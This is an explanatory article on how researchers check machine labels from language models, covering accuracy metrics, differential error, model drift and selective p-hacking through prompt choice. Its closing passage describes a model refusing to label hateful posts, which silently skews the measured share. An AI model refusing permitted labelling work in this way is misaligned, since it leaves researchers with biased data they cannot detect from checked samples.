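# Human checking of machine-generated labels in social science and legal research

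## Machine labelling and the ways people check it

Machine labelling uses software to sort texts into categories, so that a researcher or lawyer can analyse a collection too large to read. A political scientist may want to know how many of 50,000 campaign statements attack an opponent. A law firm may need to find the emails relevant to a lawsuit among several million. Large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions, now do much of this sorting. The category a model assigns to a text is called the text's machine label. Some machine labels are wrong, and people have several ways of checking for errors.

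The amount of checking varies a good deal. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers, published between 2023 and 2025, that used a language model to measure a social concept. The papers contained 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which involved labelling or coding data. For eight of the 50, the papers reported no validation, meaning no evidence that the output measured what the researchers said it measured.

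### From text to data point

Labelling starts with a codebook, which contains the written definitions and rules for sorting texts into categories. The codebook turns a construct (the concept a label should capture, such as negative campaigning) into something a reader can look for in a text. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, treat the codebook and the model as one measuring instrument because the errors depend on both.

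In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) follow a single case through the later steps. Students had typed their study goals for the coming week into a simple scripted chatbot, and the task was to score how specific each goal was. Under the codebook, "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, a goal with some detail but some vague terms scores 1, and a plan to read all five assigned articles before Friday's tutorial scores 2. The model receives each conversation along with a prompt, a written instruction that restates these rules.

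The model answers in prose. In one run it produced five numbered observations about a student's goal before giving a score of 1. To get a category, researchers either use a program that searches the answer for a number or, as Fang and colleagues prefer, force the model to return a whole number from 0 to 2 in a fixed field. They then put the number in a table beside the student's course grade and relate the two with a regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with another). The analysis no longer includes the conversation at this point, so a 2 that should have been a 1 can't be distinguished from a correct 2.

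Only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined reported how they converted the model's output into categories. Models also sometimes return a refusal instead of a label. One study in the collection discarded the texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the prompt until the model returned a number. If the filtered texts differ from the rest, discarding them skews the data before anyone has looked at a label.

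Researchers use the labels in counts and regressions, and lawyers use them to choose which documents to hand to the other side in a lawsuit.

Language models are the latest of several tools for this work. Researchers long relied on trained coders, often students, who read each text and applied the codebook by hand. Dictionaries, lists of words whose presence counts towards a category, were fast and perfectly repeatable but missed context. Trained classifiers came next. People label some of the texts, and a program learns the statistical pattern that links wording to label and uses it to label the rest. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes how researchers regarded all these automated methods as rough approximations of human reading, so they routinely compared the output with hand-made labels. A prompted language model works from instructions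 in ordinary language, which, as *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) points out, removes the need for a large hand-labelled training set. People who built a trained classifier always had human labels to test it against because they needed them for training, whereas a researcher with a prompted model can label an entire collection before any person has labelled one text.

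### Scoring machine labels against human ones

To measure a machine's errors, researchers need to compare its labels with reference labels, which people assign using a codebook. Suppose 1,000 texts have both kinds of label, and 200 of them belong to the category of interest. The machine finds 150 of those 200 and wrongly adds 40 others.

| | Machine: in category | Machine: not in category | Total |
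|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: in category | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Reference: not in category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all labels that are right, 150 plus 760 out of 1,000, or 91%. *Precision* is the share of texts the machine put in the category that belong there, 150 out of 190, or 79%. *Recall* is the share of the category's texts that the machine found, 150 out of 200, or 75%. Many papers combine precision and recall into an average called F1, here 0.77.

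Precision and recall can differ widely. Tai and Li used an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves, to sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85, so the model was usually right when it assigned that label. Recall was only 0.46, so it missed more than half of the reports that should have received the label.

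*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement among coders after correcting for chance: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Here the machine counts as one coder and the reference labels as the other. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and a yes-or-no category the formula is

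$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,o_{01}}{n_0\,n_1}$$

where $n$ is the total number of labels from both coders, $o_{01}$ is the number of texts on which they disagree, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. The 1,000 texts carry 2,000 labels. Of these, 390 are "yes" (200 from the reference, 190 from the machine) and 1,610 are "no", and the two sources disagree on 90 texts. So alpha is 1 − (1,999 × 90) / (1,610 × 390), or about 0.71. Put another way, two coders handing out those labels at random would disagree on about 31% of the texts, and these two disagree on 9%.

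*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) follows the usual convention, taken from Krippendorff, that an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. The labels from the machine with 91% accuracy therefore support only tentative conclusions.

The gap between those two verdicts widens as the category gets rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts belong, and the machine handles each kind of text as well as before, it still finds three quarters of the members (15) and wrongly adds 5% of the non-members (now 49). It therefore makes 54 errors, while a useless program that answers "not in category" every time makes only 20.

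| | 200 texts belong | 20 texts belong | 20 belong, program always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Precision | 79% | 23% | undefined |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Alpha | 0.71 | 0.33 | about 0 |

Accuracy has gone up, although more than three quarters of the texts the machine put in the category now do not belong there, and the useless program has the highest accuracy. This is because the vast majority of texts are irrelevant, so accuracy depends mostly on correct "no" labels.

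Raw agreement between human coders can also be misleadingly high when a category is rare. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a task in which about 200 of 19,000 words mark the renaming of a gene. Two people who each picked out a completely different 200 would still agree on 98% of the words. Nakamura and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, raw agreement exceeded 85% while alpha stayed below 0.45. They caution that with so few texts and so rare a category, changing one label can change alpha substantially.

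Another limit of alpha is that it stays the same if machine and human swap places, so unlike precision and recall, it doesn't show whether the machine assigns a category too often or too rarely. A good overall alpha can also hide poor agreement on part of the data. Artstein reports a project in which four people rated how coherent a conversational program's replies were. Alpha was a respectable 0.79 overall, but only 0.10 on the evasive replies, which made up about half the data.

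These figures do not show why a machine label differs from the reference label. Tai and Li note that the model may have misapplied a clear rule, the codebook may have left the rule unclear, or the reference label may be wrong. The calculations above all assume that the reference labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if the reliability of the human checkers is instead unknown, a single human label per text is not generally enough to determine the machine's true accuracy. Researchers then need repeated labelling, a way of settling disputed cases, or further assumptions.

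### Four kinds of human checking

The most thorough check is to read every text with its machine label and correct whatever is wrong. For the 1,000 texts, this would correct all 90 errors, provided the readers are right, and would also give the error rate. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this for one part of *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, which examined how programmers modify published instruction files for AI systems. A model labelled the short notes that programmers had attached to 277 sets of changes, and two of the researchers then checked all of its labels and settled their differences by discussion. The work grows with the number of texts, which is why only this small part of the project was checked in full. Full reading also replaces the machine's errors with the readers' own, which only another, independent reading would reveal.

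A random check sample is a set of texts drawn by chance from the collection for people to label, so that they can measure the machine's errors. Chance selection is what lets the result speak for the texts nobody read. A sample of 100 from the 1,000 would turn up about nine errors, give or take, and a researcher could report an error rate of roughly 9%. Correcting those nine would still leave about 81 in the data, at unknown places. (How large a sample must be is a question for a later section; rare categories need far more than 100 texts.)

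In the main part of the study by Wu and colleagues, the model labelled 1,220 records of changes to instruction files, often with several labels each, and two researchers checked a random 293. Precision was 95.9% and recall was 83.9%. Of the 1,126 records in the final analysis, 849 kept machine labels that no one had checked, so the researchers knew roughly how many of those labels were wrong but not which ones. The checkers also worked from the machine's labels instead of labelling blind, so Wu and colleagues describe their precision figure as an upper bound.

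Targeted review sends people to the texts whose machine labels look doubtful, perhaps because the model reported low confidence or because two models disagreed. It finds errors efficiently, but doubtful cases are unusual by design. Wu and colleagues checked a random sample of 293 records and also every record with a low-confidence label, which added 25 records. They removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels. On the 25 added records the checkers removed 25 labels and added two, while on the random sample they removed 30 and added 136. Reviewing only the doubtful records would have suggested that the model assigned too many labels, when its main fault across the collection was leaving labels out. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded the 25 records from their error estimate.

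Checking only doubtful cases can mislead about the size of the problem as well as its direction. In a project that extracted information from clinical trial documents, *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts confirmed 35 of the 40 outputs in which the model had least confidence, and all 24 of a random selection from the remainder. The error rate among the 40, one in eight, is clearly too high an estimate for the whole set. But the 24 correct outputs are weak evidence that the remainder had no errors, since if one in ten of those outputs were wrong, a random 24 would still all be correct about 8% of the time.

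Targeted review can also find weak spots in a codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers first label a small random sample by hand to learn how often the rules give a clear answer. They would then run several models on more texts, read the texts on which the models disagree, and revise the codebook until clearer wording stops helping.

The remaining kind of check examines the final product (the totals, the chart, the regression result or the set of documents) rather than individual labels. Desai and colleagues list several such tests, including whether the spread of labels looks plausible, whether the results fit established theory, and whether they track something measured independently. In their made-up example, labels for how safe residents feel, taken from open survey answers, ought to correlate with whether the neighbourhood's street lamps work. Checks of this kind can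 catch gross failures, such as an empty category or a reversed scale. They can also provide evidence about whether the labels capture the right construct, which agreement with reference labels may not settle. Most of the papers did not combine evidence in this way. Of the 42 tasks with some reported validation, 28 relied on one type of evidence, and comparison with an existing measurement was by far the most common.

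A plausible total is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct. In the 1,000-text example, the machine counts 190 texts and the true count is 200. Few reviewers would question that 5% discrepancy, yet it results from 40 wrong additions nearly cancelling out 50 omissions. Checking whether the labels fit a theory has a different weakness, because a researcher who trusts them only when they confirm the theory can no longer use them to test it. Comparing the labels with an independent measure, such as the street lamps, avoids this circularity, but a weak correlation could still mean either that the labels are bad or that the idea about lamps is mistaken. In a lawsuit, reading the documents about to be handed over reveals those that do not belong in the set, but not the relevant ones that were left out. Lawyers therefore also sample the discarded documents to estimate elusion, the share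 of them that should have been kept.

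## How labelling errors change a study's findings

Most studies compare groups. For example, a researcher may ask whether one party attacks its opponents more often than another, or whether refugees talk about schooling differently from their neighbours. Even if nine in ten labels are right, the study can still reach the wrong answer, because the result depends on which texts are mislabelled.

Suppose a category truly makes up 30% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's, a gap of 10 percentage points. In both groups, the machine finds 80% of the texts that belong to the category (its recall) and wrongly adds 5% of those that do not (its false-positive rate). Out of every 100 texts in group A, it finds 24 of the 30 that belong and adds 3.5 of the 70 that do not, so the measured share is 27.5%. In group B, it finds 16 of 20 and adds 4 of 80, so the measured share is 20% and the measured gap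 shrinks to 7.5 points.

Now suppose the machine's error rates differ for group B, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 13%. It correctly labels 19 of the 20 members but also labels 10.4 of the 80 non-members as members. Group B's measured share is now 29.4%, which is higher than group A's, so the finding is reversed.

| | True share | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Measured share |
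|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 80% | 5% | 90.5% | 27.5% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 20% | 80% | 5% | 92.0% | 20.0% |
| Group B, different error rates | 20% | 95% | 13% | 88.6% | 29.4% |

The arithmetic in each row is

$$\text{measured share} = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true share, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. If $r$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $r - f$, here 0.75. Errors of this kind shrink a gap but can't reverse it, as long as the machine assigns the label more readily to texts that belong than to texts that don't.

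Shrinkage can still cause a researcher to miss a difference between groups. With 200 texts in each group, a 10-point gap in correct labels would be statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time if the groups were really alike. The 7.5-point gap in the machine labels would not be significant, so the researcher would probably report no difference.

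Differential error is labelling error whose rate or direction differs between the groups being compared. It can shrink, widen or reverse a gap between them, and it is hard to detect from the usual scores. In the reversed case, pooling equal numbers of texts from the two groups would give 90% accuracy, 86% recall and 76% precision.

The same reasoning extends to regressions with several explanatory variables. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives the condition for an unbiased result. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the machine label minus the true label must average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. For a comparison of two groups, this average only needs to be the same in both. In the reversed example, it is −2.5 points in group A and +9.4 points in group B, which turns a gap of 10 points into one of −1.9.

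Yang and Wang then simulated 10,000 patient records to compare differential error with plain inaccuracy. Their hypothetical study tests whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. The true effect is 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
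| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth, though it was only slightly closer than the most accurate one (off by 0.38, against 0.43). Random flipping biases the estimate in a known direction, so a researcher who is confident that the errors are random can read 0.62 as a lower bound on the effect. The other two estimates can't be read this way unless the researcher knows which patients' reactions the labeller missed.

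Omissions and wrong additions that cancel out in one total may not cancel out in another, which matters when a researcher compares totals. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open-weight models label tweets that already had human labels. Mistral and Qwen labelled 75% and 71% of the tweets as hate speech. Zephyr labelled 43.0%, the same share as the human labels, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others. By the formula above, Zephyr's error rates would turn a true share of 20% into 33% and a true share of 60% into 51%, so a chart based on its labels would greatly understate changes in hate speech over time.

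### Errors that follow the people being studied

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for differential error in 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. Interviewers asked parents about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists labelled 789 of the interviews by hand, marking each question and answer for 19 codes, such as religious aspirations or low educational ambition. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 then labelled machine translations of the interviews. The prompts defined each code, included four worked examples and required an interpretation before the label.

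ChatGPT was the best of the three, with 91% accuracy, but its average F1 was only 0.41 because many of the codes are rare. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels reached 97% accuracy and an F1 of 0.54.

Ashwin and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by regressing them on characteristics of the person interviewed, including refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma, none of which should predict random errors. For the trained classifiers, these characteristics predicted errors in one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. For the language models, they predicted errors in many. The journal version (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) added Llama 3. According to Pita's summary in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), that version covers four models, and the best model's errors varied with respondents' characteristics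 in ten of the 19 codes.

These errors changed what a researcher would have reported. With the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts, and the sex of the eldest child made no significant difference. With ChatGPT's labels, the difference between refugees and hosts changed sign and was no longer significant, while parents whose eldest child was a son appeared significantly more likely to have low ambitions. When Ashwin and colleagues used the trained classifier to extend the human labels to more interviews, the estimate for sons was weakly in the opposite direction. The errors also distorted simple comparisons between codes. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the human labels and about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

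Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contain too little from people like those interviewed. Translation may also have contributed. Interviews held in Rohingya were translated into Bengali before a machine translated them into English, one more step than interviews held in Bengali needed. The models are several generations old, but the test doesn't depend on the model. Anyone with human labels and some background information about the authors or speakers can run it.

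Older methods have the same weakness. Researchers who lack data on voters' race often estimate it from each voter's surname and the racial make-up of the area where they live. The errors vary by place, which distorts estimates of racial gaps in outcomes that also vary by place, such as turnout. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares this method with language models and finds that the language models' estimates of racial gaps were closest to the truth for outcomes tied to geography.

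Differential error does not appear in every study. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests, across three datasets, of whether a model disagreed more with human labellers from some demographic groups than from others. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. The tests compared groups of labellers, so the result doesn't rule out errors that vary with who wrote the texts or who appears in them.

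### How often the conclusion changes

Ashwin and colleagues studied a single set of interviews. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often labelling errors change conclusions across social science. They gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, including the ideology of party manifestos, the stance of tweets and the politeness of online requests. They then had 18 language models label the texts, which people had already labelled, using five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels.

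Baumann and colleagues then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a category is more common in one set of texts than in another. For example, one hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. About half of the comparisons grouped texts by information recorded with them, such as the author's sex, and the rest grouped them by keyword, such as tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and repeated it with the labels from each model and prompt. They took the human result as correct and counted four kinds of error.

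| Error | Human labels | Machine labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% | 26% |
| Type II (missed effect) | Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% | 59% |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Type M (wrong size) | Significant difference | Significant, same direction, different size | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

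Baumann and colleagues calculate the Type I rate as a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the Type II and Type S rates as shares of the hypotheses for which they showed one. To get the overall risk of a wrong conclusion, they add Type II to Type S and average the sum with Type I. Of the 18 models, GPT-4o had the lowest risk, at 31%, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, had the highest, at 50%. Other large models also had risks of 31% or 32%. Labels assigned at random gave a risk of 53%, only slightly higher than that of the smallest models.

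The 31% figure describes a set of hypotheses in which half are true. Baumann and colleagues wrote these hypotheses themselves instead of taking them from the 21 studies, so the figure does not mean that 31% of published findings based on machine labels are wrong. It also leaves out errors in the size of a difference, which were nearly universal. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimate was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

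The table also suggests that larger models mainly reduce missed effects. The false positive (Type I) rate was between 26% and 33% across all 18 models, with no clear advantage for larger ones, although a test at the 5% level should produce false positives only 5% of the time.

The overall risk varied by task, from as low as 5% for spotting humour to above 65% for some models on political ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of issues. Better label scores lowered the risk on average, but on one task some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between the risk and agreement among the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

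Closeness to the significance threshold mattered more. When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the machine labels produced a false positive nearly 70% of the time. Part of this is unavoidable, because changing a handful of labels can make a borderline result significant, and a p-value just below 5% is only slightly stronger evidence than one just above it. Errors were also most common when the machine-based result was near the threshold, so a researcher who has only machine labels can treat such a result as a warning. Results far from the threshold were safer, but Baumann and colleagues still found substantial error rates among them.

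They also ran a regression to see which features of a study predicted a wrong conclusion. The features together explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher can't use them to tell in advance whether a particular result is safe. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference to begin with, 21% from the task, 10% from distance to the threshold, 8% from the F1 score and about 0.1% from the style of the prompt (with or without examples, brief or detailed).

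### Getting a wanted result on purpose

The tiny figure for prompts means only that detailed prompts, or prompts with examples, were not reliably safer than others after accounting for the F1 score and the other predictors. Rewording a prompt can still change an individual result, and researchers can exploit this by trying several versions and reporting the one that gave the result they wanted.

Baumann and colleagues counted how often at least one combination of model and prompt would have produced a given wrong answer. A researcher who wanted a significant difference could have obtained one for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They could also have hidden a real difference in 98% of cases and reversed its direction in 68%. These figures assume a free choice among about 90 to 126 combinations, including very small models that a reviewer might question. With only the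 seven best models, a researcher could still have produced a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses and missed a real effect for 68%.

A reader of the finished paper would see one model and one sensible prompt. If the researcher shared both, anyone who reran them might well get the same labels and result. Honest researchers face a milder form of the problem, because they also have to pick a model and a prompt, usually without knowing which other choices would have changed the result.

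### What the risk estimates leave open

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. Not all researchers accept this, and the machine may have been right in some of the cases they count as errors. They dropped texts on which human labellers disagreed, which makes the reference labels cleaner but removes many of the texts that are hardest to label. They also use "no effect" loosely, to cover any difference too small to reach significance in the human labels. They checked how much this uncertainty affects their estimates and found the estimates largely stable.

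The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The 18 models include GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, all well behind what a researcher can use in late 2026. Baumann and colleagues also limited each answer to 20 tokens (roughly 15 words), which left no room for the step-by-step reasoning that newer models do before they answer. Within each family, larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk from 37% to 32%. The 31% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for current models, and the trend by size does not show how much the risk would fall with better training.

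In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 newer models, from GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), on two tasks where the right answer is known without human labellers. In the first, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews is presumably zero. In the second, the models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. Across the full dataset, the later day had fewer calories half the time.

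Thomas and colleagues ran each model under 11 settings, varying the prompt, the randomness of the output and the number of texts per request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given them in batches of ten. The five newest models each labelled fewer than 3% as AI-written under every setting that gave usable answers. This is encouraging, although a model that answered "human" every time would do equally well.

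For the food diaries, Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs of days, the rate must reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 184 usable combinations of model and setting reached 59%, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so false positives were rare at this sample size. But a rate of 53% would be significant if it persisted across about 750 pairs, and studies that use machine labels often have many thousands of texts.

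A setting that produced a false effect in one model usually did not produce it in the next model released. The effect vanished in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues see this as a defence against deliberate manipulation, because a researcher who commits to using the next model released cannot tune the prompt to it. It also means that an honest researcher's finding may depend on when they did the labelling.

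Thomas and colleagues mostly studied tasks with no real effect. Yang and Wang took two published studies that had found an effect and replaced the original labels with labels from eight open-weight models. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which trained people had scored the children's essays. Every model's scores showed that the programme worked, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

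The other study concerned economic news on Russian state television. Using labels from crowd workers, it had found that the broadcaster linked Russian officials to good news more than to bad. Some of the eight models reproduced this result, while two reversed it. For half of the news fragments, one of those two, Gemma-3-27B, gave different labels from a model that reproduced the result. The reanalysis can't settle which labels were right, because crowd workers can misread a fragment too, but some of the labels must be wrong, since they lead to opposite findings.

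### Why more text does not help

When researchers report a margin of error, it normally covers only the chance involved in which texts they happened to sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that it should also cover the choice of model and prompt. In simplified form, the variance (the squared standard error) of an average based on machine labels is

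$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}$$

for $N$ texts, $V$ prompts and $M$ models, where each $\sigma^2$ measures how much the labels vary from one text, prompt or model to another. (Messing's full formula also covers combinations, such as a model that is unusually strict on certain texts.) The usual margin of error contains only the first term. Labelling more texts shrinks that term and leaves the others untouched, so a study with one model and one prompt ends up with a very narrow margin around whatever that pairing happens to produce.

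Messing had three models judge each of 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, under five wordings of the prompt. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of model and prompt. A 95% margin of error should contain the target 95% of the time. Margins based on a single model and prompt did reasonably well with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

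The same thing happens in the two-group example. With 1,000 texts in each group, the false gap of 1.9 points is smaller than its standard error, and a careful researcher would not treat it as a real difference. With 10,000 texts in each group, the gap is three standard errors wide, so the study would find a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

In Messing's data, the choice of model usually mattered more than the wording of the prompt. On a set of 141 safety ratings, differences among the judging models accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. But a flawed prompt can have a large effect. On a multiple-choice test, four sound wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance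 due to prompt wording to 70%.

Messing recommends running a small pilot with several models and prompts to find the largest source of variation, then averaging over that source. This deals with disagreement among models, but it can't detect an error that they share. If every model in the pilot over-assigned the category in group B, their average would reverse the finding just as a single model does, and their close agreement would make the margin of error look trustworthy. Conversely, a prompt that raises the measured share equally in both groups adds to the variance of each share but doesn't change the gap between them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs correct labels for some texts from each group.

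## Why errors in proprietary models go unexplained, and what to record and retest

Suppose a check sample shows that the model labelled a campaign statement as an attack on an opponent when the statement only criticises a tax. A researcher can use the sample to estimate how often the model makes this kind of mistake, but not to learn why it made this one. The sample also describes the model only as it was on the day of labelling, so the researcher cannot tell from it whether the model would make the same mistake again.

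Researchers may only need to know how often the labels are wrong. If 9% are wrong and the errors are alike in every group, they can judge how far to trust a comparison without knowing why any single label is wrong. The cause matters if they want to repair the prompt, predict which other texts have the same error, or defend the label on a particular document. Researchers who plan to label more texts later or repeat the study need to know whether the error would recur.

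The causes of errors are especially hard to find in a proprietary model, which outsiders can use only through a service its owner runs. The owner does not release the weights, the numbers set in training that turn an input into an output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles. The *versioning problem* is that one model name may refer to different systems at different times. The *credit assignment problem* is that the language model is only one part of a larger product, so outsiders can't tell which part produced an output. The *information restriction problem* is that the service returns little besides text.

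Their paper is about research that draws conclusions about models, for example that one model is better than another at some task. They consider closed models generally unsuitable for such research, but that view doesn't automatically apply to a study of campaign statements, which draws conclusions about the statements. They accept closed models for producing solutions that people can then verify, such as mathematical proofs. A finished set of labels is similar, except that people usually verify only a sample of it. Saved labels stay the same whatever happens to the model. But a researcher who measures an error rate in March and assumes it holds for texts labelled in June is predicting how a model will behave, so the paper's argument applies in full.

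### Changing versions and retired models

An owner can change a model in several ways without renaming it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, new hidden instructions and quantization (storing the weights less precisely, usually to cut costs). A dated version name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, reduces the uncertainty, although *OLAF* (2025) notes that even a version name does not guarantee fixed weights. An undated name leaves more uncertainty. GPT-4o, for example, had three dated versions, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that the default could change with each release.

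In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew early attention to the problem by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including whether a number is prime. According to Michaelov and colleagues, performance on that task differed by up to 60% between versions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) objects that the comparison could not show a model changing under an unchanged name, because the versions were openly different. A large change in performance on a yes-or-no test can also reflect a new default answer instead of a lost ability. This distinction matters less for someone labelling texts, since a new default answer changes the labels too.

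Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where companies serve models) and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, but a lasting shift suggests that something in the system has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Two of the companies they contacted said they could not share details, and two did not reply.

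Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models hosted by other companies, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the study. So a researcher who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may get less stability than one who uses a dated proprietary version. This counts against a suggestion by Michaelov and colleagues that hosting services resolve the versioning problem. However, no company confirmed a specific change, the method works only where the service returns probabilities, and a shift after the letter "x" doesn't prove that any label would change.

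Owners also withdraw old models. Both versions of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 comparison are gone, so nobody can repeat that test. Once a labelling project's model is withdrawn, readers can still compare a saved label with its text, but they can't alter the text and run the model again to see which words led to the mistake.

### What a user cannot see

Most chat products add a system prompt to what the researcher types, a set of instructions from the product's owner that the user doesn't see. Filters may block or alter the answer afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues recount that on three occasions in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, answered users under a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these and a faulty update for the other. A researcher who used Grok to label texts at one of those times could have got unusual labels because of the modified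 prompt, not the codebook or the texts.

A model's labels can also depend on how the researcher accesses it. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, note that one model can behave differently through a web page and through an API, the interface that programs use, because the system prompts and safety layers differ. The web version may also remember earlier conversations, so one text could affect the label of the next. Elephant in the Lab's *The Invisible Orchestrator* adds that ChatGPT 5 automatically determines whether to search the internet. A label might then depend on a web page the researcher never saw.

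Researchers also can't control some settings. Temperature controls how random the output is, and researchers often set it to zero to get more consistent labels. Feuerriegel and colleagues explain that differences in hardware can still change the output at zero, and some newer models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature.

Other causes of error are hard to identify when the training data are undisclosed. If the training data included a published dataset with its labels, the model may reproduce those labels from memory, and its accuracy on that dataset would overstate its accuracy on new texts. A model may also make errors because its training data included too little text similar to what it is labeling. Ashwin and colleagues suspected this with their refugee interviews, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what the training data contained.

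With output probabilities, a researcher could at least tell close calls from confident mistakes. A model can return "attack" whether it gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and only 164 (23%) returned any probabilities. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence instead, but Michaelov and colleagues caution that the stated number may not match the probability the model assigned.

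### Refusals that remove texts selectively

Refusals can distort a result even if every label the model returns is correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 social media posts contain hate speech, and the model refuses to label 30% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others. It then labels 140 hateful posts and 784 others, so the measured share of hate speech is 15% instead of 20%. Checking a sample of the labelled posts would reveal no errors, because the distortion comes entirely from the 76 posts the model refused to label.

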